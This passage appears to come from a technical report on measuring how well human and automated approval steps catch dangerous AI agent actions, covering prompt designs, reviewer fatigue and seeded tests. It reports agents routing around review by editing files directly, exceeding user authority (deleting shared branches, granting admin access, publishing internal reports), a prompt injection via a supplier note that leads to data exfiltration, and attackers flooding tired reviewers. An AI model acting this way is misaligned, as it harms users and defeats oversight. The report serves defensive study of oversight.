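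Part of the problem was that the automated reviewer did not see every action. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 per cent were file edits inside the project, which run without review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file directly and achieved the same effect without a check. But even among the actions it did see, the reviewer blocked only 29.7 per cent of the dangerous ones and 31.9 per cent of the safe ones, so on this test it could not usefully tell them apart.

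Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests ambiguous, so the 81 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. They also tested the early 2026 version, which Anthropic later improved. Their result is most relevant to vague requests such as "clean up old branches". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a related weakness. In a replay of 50 sessions, the automated reviewer approved 1,428 of 1,435 tool calls. It approved one deletion because local file operations were generally acceptable, even though the deletion went beyond what the user had authorised.

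When Anthropic examined the real overreaching actions that its automated reviewer had missed, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user knows whether "clean up old branches" included the shared ones, which is a reason to expect a person to add more than the 5 per cent credit in Anthropic's experiment. The paid testers had no such advantage, because they could recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing what someone had meant. Asking the user directly about consent might therefore catch more of the automated reviewer's misses than asking for general approval of a command, but no published joint counts test this.

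The person's answer must also be able to stop an action, but not override a correct block. If an action runs only when both the automated reviewer and the person allow it, a second check can't increase the number of misses on the same set of decisions. If the person can overrule the automated reviewer, it can. If the testers had decided what to do with the 937 commands that the automated reviewer blocked, and had made the same choices as before, they would have allowed 800 of them. In total, 916 of the 1,053 commands would have run, instead of the 116 that the automated reviewer allowed.

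People would probably have been more careful if they had been warned that the automated reviewer had blocked the command, so the real number might be much lower. Claude Code limits such overrides by blocking some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To proceed, the user has to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

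## How the prompt and the choice of actions change the catch rate

A company that wants reviewers to catch more of the dangerous actions can show them better evidence or ask them about fewer actions. It will usually have to do both, because better evidence takes longer to read.

### Harm assembled over several steps

Some dangerous actions look safe in any prompt that shows only the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing an attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has authorised both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent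 put in the file several steps earlier.

An approval prompt at the earlier step, when the agent copied the invoice rows, might not have helped, because an agent may have good reason to copy them while calculating totals. To see the harm, the reviewer has to connect the user's restriction, the copied rows and the pending message.

Standing permissions have the same weakness. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks*, a user answering a product enquiry lets the agent search files and send email attachments without asking again. The agent later searches the user's whole home directory, compresses a sensitive file and emails the archive to an outsider. The search and the email both use tools the user has already approved.

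### Four versions of the same prompt

The study with the invoice example also tested whether better prompts help. It gave each of 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs, with 20 people per design. Everyone judged six safe requests and six that broke the user's restrictions. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, the violation depended on earlier steps, as it did in the invoice example.

The first group saw a short description of the action. The second also saw the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also saw the user's original restrictions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but organised around the consequence of the action. For the invoices, the fourth group saw a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor, and the relevant log entries were highlighted.

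| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Catch rate | False refusals | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Log organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The effect of reorganising that information is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points in this last step, but the 95 per cent credible interval ranges from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

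False refusals rose along with the catch rate because reviewers with more evidence were also more willing to refuse. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and their threshold for refusing fell from 1.4 to 1.1. If the last group had kept false refusals at 8.3 per cent, it would have caught about 65 per cent of unsafe requests instead of 76. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from telling safe and unsafe requests apart more accurately, and the rest from greater caution.

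The consequence statement didn't help with every kind of violation. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the plain log or the reorganised one. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

These catch rates are higher than we should expect in everyday use, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe. The correction for rarity used earlier for Yan's results lowers the catch rate from 45 per cent to between 14 and 22 per cent for the short description, and from 76 per cent to between 40 and 52 per cent for the consequence design. The correction assumes that rarity affects all four designs equally, which nobody has tested. The participants were unpaid volunteers judging invented scenarios, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

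### Where the evidence comes from

Participants always saw a correct account of the consequence, so the experiment did not test how reviewers respond to a wrong one. To produce that account, a real product would need software that records every tool call and tracks which sources went into each file. The researchers' prototype flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. When part of the record was missing, it flagged 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete.

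The agent must not write what the reviewer sees, since the reviewer could then repeat its mistakes.

Software that can describe a violation can often block it too, so an assessor would measure the person's contribution against automatic blocking. In tests with one agent, letting the prototype block actions reduced successful attacks from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. A person who only confirmed those blocks would prevent no further attacks. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks evidence.

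A clearer display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1 per cent (37 of 48 judgements) with the new display and 72.9 per cent (35 of 48) with the ordinary one. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

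The study is small, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Confidence may have risen because the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when the assessment was wrong. The consequence design gave no verdict and drew on a separate record. People's stated confidence was closer to the truth with that design than with the other three, so a better display doesn't necessarily cause false confidence. But an assessor shouldn't accept faster or more confident reviews as evidence of a higher catch rate.

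### A budget for review time

According to Anthropic, permission prompts can require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At the median response times, answering 200 prompts would take about 54 minutes with the short description (16.3 seconds each), 111 minutes with the consequence design, and 129 minutes with the full log (38.6 seconds each). The real totals are probably higher, because medians give little weight to unusually slow decisions and these figures exclude the time people need to get back to interrupted work.

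Few developers will spend two hours a day on approvals. Suppose a user spends 20 minutes reading prompts and approves the rest unread. The table combines the catch rates corrected for rarity with the earlier formula for lapses in attention.

| Prompt | Prompts read in 20 minutes | Catch rate at 200 prompts a day | Catch rate at 30 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 74 | 5–8% | 14–22% |
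| Exact arguments | 51 | 6–8% | 22–31% |
| Restrictions and full log | 31 | 5–7% | 31–42% |
| Log organised around the consequence | 36 | 7–9% | 40–52% |

At 200 prompts a day, the design of the prompt hardly matters, because better evidence takes longer to read and the user gets through fewer prompts, which offsets the gain. At 30 a day, the user can read them all, and the best design catches more than twice as many dangerous actions as the worst. Better evidence therefore helps much only when the user has few enough prompts to read. These figures are illustrative, because they assume that users read each prompt completely or ignore it, while real users would skim some.

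Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer made no errors in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. The test set contained 125 agent actions, many of them hard to classify. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions.

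This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. The simulation also illustrates how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by making the agent issue many harmless requests before a dangerous one. Fifty harmless requests gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success when the software sent 88 per cent of routine actions for approval, but the same attack failed when it sent 26 per cent.

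### Choosing which actions need approval

The usual advice is to reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by these two properties. Amazon Web Services gives similar guidance in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Actions that only read data need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval.

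It also matters whether a person can judge the action. If reviewers can't see what is wrong, a prompt uses their time without reducing the risk. One way to compare actions is to calculate how much harm each minute of review prevents:

harm prevented per minute = chance of danger × harm × catch rate × stopping rate ÷ minutes of review

The figures below are invented and assume that every refusal holds.

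| Action | Chance of danger | Harm | Catch rate | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a supplier | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | 70% | 40 s | $4.20 |
| Script whose contents the prompt doesn't show | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | 5% | 40 s | $0.30 |
| File edit the user can undo | 1 in 100 | $10 | 50% | 15 s | $0.20 |

The file edit can run without approval because mistakes are easy to reverse. The script is as dangerous as the payment, but asking a person to approve it does little to reduce the risk. A company would do better to run the script in a sandbox or have an automated reviewer read its contents first.

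Exempting actions from approval lowers coverage, but the reviewer's closer attention to the remaining prompts can far outweigh that loss. Suppose the 30 most important of the 200 daily prompts account for 80 per cent of the expected harm. With the consequence design and a perfect stopping rate, asking about only those 30 would give a credit of 0.32 to 0.42. Asking about all 200 would give at most 0.09.

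Thirty prompts a day may be achievable, since only 0.8 per cent of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Identifying those calls reliably is harder. AWS warns that an attacker could plant text that causes a model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk, and recommends using fixed rules for the final decision.

People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers may differ less, but two companies that both claim to review "high-risk actions" could review very different sets of actions.

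### When to check during a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a mathematical model of when an agent should stop for confirmation, which they presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. The model balances the time people spend on checks against the time they lose when they find an error late. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is:

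T(*i*, *j*) = C + P₀ × R + Σ Pₘ × (Dₘ + Fₘ + Aₘ + Rₘ)

C is the time needed for the check. P₀ is the chance that every step since the last check is correct, and R is the shortest expected time to finish from there. The sum covers each step *m* where the first error could occur, and Pₘ is the probability that it occurs at that step. Dₘ is the time the user then needs to find the error, Fₘ is the time to explain the correction, Aₘ is the time the agent needs to redo the work, and Rₘ is the shortest expected time for the rest. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total.

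For example, an agent in the shopping task had to complete eight steps and got each one right 87.5 per cent of the time, so it got all eight right 34 per cent of the time. Each step took 20 seconds to redo. If the agent made a mistake in step 2, a user who checked only at the end would wait 140 seconds while it redid steps 2 to 8. A user who checked after step 4 would wait 60 seconds while it redid steps 2 to 4.

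In an experiment with 48 people, checks at times chosen by the model reduced the average completion time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. Most participants (81 per cent) preferred the extra checks. The checks reduced completion time by about 29 per cent when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late.

The model is useful for ordinary mistakes but not for deciding when to stop a dangerous action, because it assumes that the user recognises any error at a check and that the agent can then redo the work. If an agent leaks a password in step 3, a check after step 4 is too late. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. A company could use the model to schedule routine checks and always require approval immediately before an irreversible action.

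### Approving plans

Asking people to approve a plan instead of each action also reduces the number of prompts. If one plan replaced 20 prompts that included full logs, it would free almost 13 minutes for reading the plan and reviewing other actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of individual requests, but these figures aren't catch rates, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans or requests were dangerous.

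If users rejected plans for reasons unrelated to danger, they would still reject about 39 per cent of the dangerous ones. But this would prevent little harm, because the agent usually revises a rejected plan. If a user objects to the choice of database, the agent may switch databases but keep the same unsafe deletion. The first rejection would then count as a catch even though it did not stop the deletion.

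A sensible plan can also make people less critical of the result. In an earlier round of their research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three displays with 12 other participants. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 15 of 23 when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

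Plan approval also can't catch a danger that arises after the user approves the plan. In the invoice example, the original plan would have been to reconcile the invoices and send the totals to the auditor, and the user should approve that plan. The agent read the attacker's instructions only later, so sending the file would still need its own approval, with evidence of what the file contained.

### Narrower standing permissions

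Standing permissions also reduce the number of prompts, but an "always allow" button often covers every future use of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a narrower version with 16 people, who could permanently allow an action within limits, such as searches in one folder or emails to one recipient. Any later action outside those limits triggered another prompt.

Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions when it had these limits, compared with 13.3 per cent when it covered the whole tool. The narrower permissions let 41.9 per cent of tool calls run without a new prompt. If they reduced a user's 200 daily prompts by the same share, 116 would remain, and reviewing those with full logs would take 75 minutes instead of 129. That is still too much reading for most people, so a company would also need to choose which actions need approval.

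Narrow permissions also leave more actions subject to approval than broad ones do. The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Permission for a whole tool would have let all 291 run without a prompt, while the narrower system detected 278. This comparison favours the researchers' software because they labelled the actions using its own definition of a boundary. Many of those actions may also have been harmless.

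The study doesn't report how often participants refused when the agent exceeded its limits, so an assessor needs to get that catch rate from another source. It could be higher than the rate for routine prompts, because a prompt that appears only when the agent exceeds its limits signals something unusual, more like an alarm in an industrial plant.

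## Measuring the catch rate of a working approval step

A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate with a seeded test. It shows a reviewer a harmless imitation of a dangerous request during normal work and records whether the reviewer refuses it. This involves much less guesswork than borrowing a catch rate from elsewhere, which may not fit the company's agents, prompts and reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends such tests for people who oversee agents. Anthropic used the same method on its paid testers, with one test per session.

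### Lessons from airports and phishing tests

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to some of the images of passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent, and records whether the screener presses the alarm button. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea in *One year later* to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

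In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more of the projected items were also more likely to find the real ones, so the projection tests do measure a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones, so a screener's catch rate on projected items may overstate their catch rate on real ones.

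The average score on projected images rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images.

Companies test their staff in a similar way with imitation phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten of these emails to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation. About 2 per cent of recipients clicked the link in the least effective email and about 31 per cent in the most effective, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the test. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 per cent. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain and colleagues (2022) found that training people after they clicked could make them more susceptible to phishing.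 An assessor should therefore use seeded tests to measure reviewers, but should not assume that the tests also improve them.

Tests can also cause resentment. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and later apologised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer who loses pay for each missed test can protect herself by refusing anything unusual.

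A company can avoid some of this by telling reviewers that it will run tests, without saying when, and by promising to use the results to assess the approval step rather than individual reviewers.

### Designing the tests

The requests should cover each class of action for which the assessor wants to claim credit. Past incidents and near misses are good models because they involve real dangers. Anthropic describes several that its automated reviewer blocked inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

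| Class of action | Dangerous test request | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Delete shared branches when the user meant local ones | Delete a local branch the agent created |
| Publication | Publish an internal report on a public site | Save the report to another internal drive |
| Access | Grant full administrative control | Grant the read-only access the user asked for |
| Payment | Pay a supplier into an account that doesn't match the records | Pay the same supplier into the correct account |

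The harmless counterparts show whether reviewers can tell dangerous requests from safe ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that some cabin baggage screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a projected threat, while one did so for 19 per cent of such bags. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of dangerous requests has a d′ of 2.1 if they refuse 3 per cent of safe ones, but only 1.1 if they refuse 19 per cent.

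The company needs to agree that a request is dangerous before using it in the test. Turan measured only moderate agreement about the risk of 125 agent actions, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two or three people who know the systems should judge each request, taking as much time as they need. If they disagree because the user's instructions are missing, the company can add those instructions. Discarding every difficult case would make the test easier than real work.

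Approving a test prompt must not carry out the action it describes. The safest method is to hold the agent's real tool call and change only the text on the reviewer's screen, so that the test prompt has no command attached. Any accounts, addresses and folders named in the text should be fictional too, in case a reviewer copies the displayed command and runs it by hand. Whatever the reviewer answers, the software then shows the real request for a separate decision. The agent should not receive the answer to the test, since an apparent approval could affect what it does next. The security team also needs a way to recognise a test if a reviewer reports one as an attack.

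The approval prompt should include everything a reviewer would normally see, such as the agent's explanation and the user's original request. A command inserted into an unrelated task without that context would lack the persuasive but mistaken reasoning that often accompanies real overreach.

The software can give each prompt the same small chance, such as 1 in 500, of becoming a test, because reviewers could learn to expect tests that came at regular intervals. For each test, the company records the reviewer's answer, how long the prompt was visible in the active window, the class of action, and how many prompts the reviewer had already answered in that session.

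To count false refusals in normal work, a second person examines a sample of the real requests that reviewers refused and sorts them into three groups: dangerous requests, safe requests that the user wanted, and requests that the user refused because the agent had taken the wrong approach.

These tests measure only the catch rate, so the company has to estimate coverage and the stopping rate separately.

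### How many tests are enough

If a reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, and the tests are independent, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *c*ⁿ. For a catch rate of 90 per cent, the chance of 29 catches in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. If a reviewer catches all 29, we can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the catch rate is above 90 per cent. To claim a rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence, we need 299 catches in a row.

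The test can also allow some misses, provided the company fixes the number of tests in advance.

| Catch rate to support | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good reviewers will often fail a test that requires them to catch 29 dangerous requests in a row. Someone who catches 95 per cent of such requests has only a 23 per cent chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer.

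At one test per 500 prompts and 100 prompts a day, a reviewer sees one test every five working days. Running 29 tests takes 145 working days, and running 299 takes about six years. A claim that one reviewer reduces risk by a factor of 100 is therefore almost impossible to support with tests at this rate.

A poor catch rate is much quicker to discover. A reviewer with a true rate of 90 per cent would miss two or more of the first three tests less than 3 per cent of the time, so that result after three weeks is already good evidence that the true rate is lower.

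Most companies will need to estimate a moderate catch rate more than they will need to prove a high one. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), where *c* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of tests. If reviewers catch 30 per cent, 40 tests give a margin of about 14 percentage points and 100 tests give about 9. Even 40 tests would be enough to distinguish this team from one that catches 60 per cent.

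### Combining results from several reviewers

Twenty reviewers who each answer 100 prompts a day together see four tests a day. They reach 29 tests in eight working days and 299 in 75, so pooling their results makes the larger test practical.

An average can hide a very weak reviewer. If nine reviewers each catch 98 per cent of dangerous requests and a tenth catches 20 per cent, the team's average is still about 90 per cent. This would matter most if the tenth reviewed most changes to the production database. The average should give more weight to reviewers whose requests could together cause more harm.

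Pooled tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each reviewer takes *m* tests and the correlation between a reviewer's answers is *ρ*, the effective number of tests is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, if 20 reviewers take 15 tests each and the correlation is 0.1, their 300 tests provide only as much information as 125 independent ones. Repeating a few test requests many times causes a similar problem, because the results may apply only to those requests.

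Scoring individuals takes far more tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. If a score has consequences for the person, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 tests. At one test a week, a reviewer would need about two years to complete 100, so few companies could fairly discipline someone based on their score.

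Easy tests make individual scores less reliable because nearly everyone passes. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, screeners of cabin bags had very high scores, and the correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months. Screeners of checked bags saw more difficult images, and the same correlation reached 0.70 after one month. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

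### Biases in the measured rate

Adding test requests makes dangerous-looking requests more common, which tends to raise the catch rate. If 1 real request in 5,000 is dangerous, adding tests at a rate of 1 in 500 makes dangerous-looking requests 11 times as common. A rate of 1 in 50 would give a single reviewer 29 tests in about 15 working days, but would bias the measured catch rate further upward.

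A company can estimate this bias by randomly assigning reviewers to different seeding rates. Suppose reviewers catch 50 per cent of tests when 1 request in 100 is dangerous and 38 per cent when 1 in 1,000 is. That is a drop of about 0.3 on the bell-curve scale used earlier to correct for rarity. If another tenfold reduction causes the same drop, reviewers would catch about 27 per cent at 1 in 10,000. For rare events, the formula for an ideal reviewer's threshold predicts equal drops on this scale, but real reviewers may depart from it, so the result is only a rough guide.

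Knowing about the tests may also make people more alert. The company can look for this by comparing decision times and refusals of real requests before and after it announces the tests. If the company plans to keep testing permanently, any added alertness is part of the approval step and should count toward the catch rate. The measured rate will probably be too high if testing stops once the assessor has measured it.

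Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. In one study cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. The company should change who writes the test requests and compare results for new and reused ones. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the reused requests and 50 per cent of the new ones, 50 per cent is the better estimate of their catch rate.

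Immediate feedback can also mislead screeners. They learn straight away whether a suspicious item was a projection, and once the machine reports that it was not, they may wrongly assume the bag is safe. For approvals, the company could withhold results until the end of a measurement period, except when a reviewer begins to respond to a test as a real emergency.

Even unfamiliar tests may be easier to catch than real dangers, as the covert tests at the airport suggest. A company can run a similar test by having a security team attack an agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems while reviewers handle the agent's requests as normal work. The agent then proposes the dangerous action after its own sequence of steps and gives its own explanation. These exercises take more work than altered prompts, but a few dozen could show whether tests with altered prompts greatly overstate the catch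 rate.

### Reporting the result

A single catch rate for all tests can be misleading if the mix of tests differs from the mix of real dangers. The counts below are invented and describe 240 tests across a team.

| Class of action | Caught in the first 20 prompts of a session | Caught after 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Data sent outside the company | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
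| Payment | 34 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The team caught 57 per cent of all tests. If data leaks accounted for 70 per cent of the expected harm, deletions for 20 per cent and payments for 10 per cent, with the harm spread evenly between early and late prompts, the catch rate weighted by harm would be about 44 per cent. The catch rate for data leaks late in a session is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 36 per cent. The report should give these counts and intervals alongside the false refusal rate, the seeding rate and the dates of the tests.

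CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes projection data in which airport baggage screeners' detection also fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Careless reviewers may reach the later prompts sooner, so the company should compare each reviewer's early and late results to find out whether long sessions cause such a fall.

### Cheaper signs of a failing check

Logs can give an earlier warning than seeded tests, though none of the usual signs measures the catch rate.

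Decisions made too fast for the reviewer to have read the request are the strongest of these signs, because nobody can assess a long and unfamiliar command in one second. Slow decisions are much weaker evidence of care. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent longer on the defects they found, but the time recorded in a log may be mostly waiting.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yet from the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers probably took longer to get to each change and then read it less closely.

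A better use of timing is to check whether a reviewer takes longer over complex requests than simple ones, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a sign of attention. Keyboard and mouse activity would be a poor substitute. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 62 per cent of their time not typing when they resolved a task's hidden defect, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. They may have spent that time reading or thinking.

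A refusal rate near zero is harder to interpret, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to refuse if the agent is good. The number of prompts also matters. A user who refuses 3 per cent of requests at random will refuse none of 100 about one time in 20, so a single day without refusals means little. Going 1,000 prompts without a refusal would be very unusual for such a user and would justify extra tests.

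Trends in approval rates are ambiguous in the same way. The reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues approved 30.1 per cent of agents' changes in their earlier reviews and 36.8 per cent in their later ones, while their requests for corrections halved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to comment less. But reviewers have less to comment on when a change is good, and the agents received updates during the study, so better code could explain both trends.

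Another sign is that reviewers can't explain what they recently approved. Reid and colleagues recommend asking them to reconstruct completed work, including what happened, what evidence they used and where they could have intervened. This tests understanding more directly than timing does, although no study yet links the answers to catch rates for agent actions. People forget routine decisions even when they made them carefully, so the questions should come within minutes of the approval.

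A short quiz could ask reviewers which of four folders the last approved command changed. Random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of reviewers answer correctly, about 20 per cent knew the answer, since (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20. The others may have read the command and forgotten it, but such a low figure would be a good reason to run seeded tests.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor sign of whether they caught a defect, because programmers in the same study by Dissanayake and colleagues were highly confident about most of the defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings weren't useful for comparing people, since some participants gave higher ratings than others. A rating below a reviewer's usual level may therefore help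 identify a missed defect, but only while the reviewer has no reason to exaggerate.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, so it can be offered after one miss. Retraining needs more evidence, because even a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests has a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten tests. If misses rise across the team, the workload is a more likely cause than any one reviewer. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and, when demand exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers.

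## Worked estimates for five kinds of approval step

A company that hasn't yet tested its own reviewers can estimate the credit from published figures and judgement. The table gives such estimates for five kinds of approval step. The first four rows compare the step with no check, and the last compares a person plus an automated reviewer with the automated reviewer alone. Each cell with three figures gives low, central and high values.

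| Approval step | Coverage | Catch rate | Credit | Central risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent command prompts in a coding session | 0.75 | 0.05 / 0.136 / 0.17 | 4% / 10% / 13% | 1.1 |
| Consumer assistant that asks about a few visible actions | 0.8 / 0.9 / 1 | 0.24 / 0.30 / 0.61 | 19% / 27% / 61% | 1.4 |
| Rare production change, checked against independent evidence | 0.8 / 0.9 / 0.95 | 0.43 / 0.77 / 0.90 | 34% / 69% / 86% | 3.3 |
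| The same change, judged from the agent's summary | 0.8 / 0.9 / 0.95 | 0 / 0.45 / 0.475 | 0% / 41% / 45% | 1.7 |
| Person behind an automated reviewer | 1 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.11 | 2% / 5% / 11% of the remaining risk | 1.05 |

The low credits combine the pessimistic inputs and the high credits the optimistic ones, so the ranges aren't confidence intervals. Every row also assumes a stopping rate of 1, which is generous. At 0.65, the lowest rate compatible with OpenAI's few recorded denials, the central credits would fall to 7, 18, 45, 26 and 3 per cent.

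### Frequent command prompts

The coverage comes from Anthropic's count of sessions that start with prompts switched off. The three catch rates are its paid testers' rates late in a session, overall, and early in a session.

Treating all sessions as equally risky is a judgement. The central credit falls from 12 to 7 per cent as the expected harm of sessions without prompts rises from a third to three times that of the others.

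The catch rate affects the credit far more than the share of sessions with a prompt does. Prompting in every session would raise the central credit only from 10 to 14 per cent. If developers refuse dangerous commands in their own code three times as often as the testers did, the credit is about 31 per cent. That is well above the range in the table, but it still reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.4.

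### A consumer assistant

An assistant that asks before it spends money or deletes a message must be able to recognise those actions. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's name, description and input format and sorts the tool by its likely consequences. It agreed with human labels on the main action for 90 of 100 new tools. This loosely supports a central coverage of 0.9, though some errors would cause an unnecessary prompt rather than a missed one. The low value of 0.8 comes from the participants who set standing rules and then saw 81 per cent of the overreaching actions. The high value assumes that the assistant asks about everything.

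An action can also escape review because the product has no category for it. In Yan's experiment, 5 of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories that users could set rules for, and ran without a prompt. All five were part of the user's task. But the categories also did not cover running code or controlling a physical device, so a real assistant with those abilities could do serious harm without asking for approval.

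The low and central catch rates come from Yan's result after the correction for rarity, 24 to 35 per cent. The high value comes from the volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* who saw a statement of each action's consequence. They refused 33 of 40 requests in which the violation was recognisable from the action itself. The same correction lowers that 83 per cent to between 49 and 61 per cent. The high value is based on only 40 decisions, which is enough to justify trying a prompt that states consequences, but not enough to assume the higher catch rate before testing it.

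Again, the catch rate affects the credit most. With coverage at its central value, raising the catch rate from 0.24 to 0.61 increases the credit from 22 to 55 per cent. Varying coverage across its whole range changes the credit only from 24 to 30 per cent.

An assistant that prompts only where users have chosen "ask" may do much worse. Yan's participants refused 33 per cent of the overreach they saw under such rules, or 8 to 14 per cent after the correction. With coverage of 0.81, the credit for their refusals would be about 7 to 11 per cent. Any actions blocked by a "never" rule would be credited to the rule instead.

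### A production change with independent evidence

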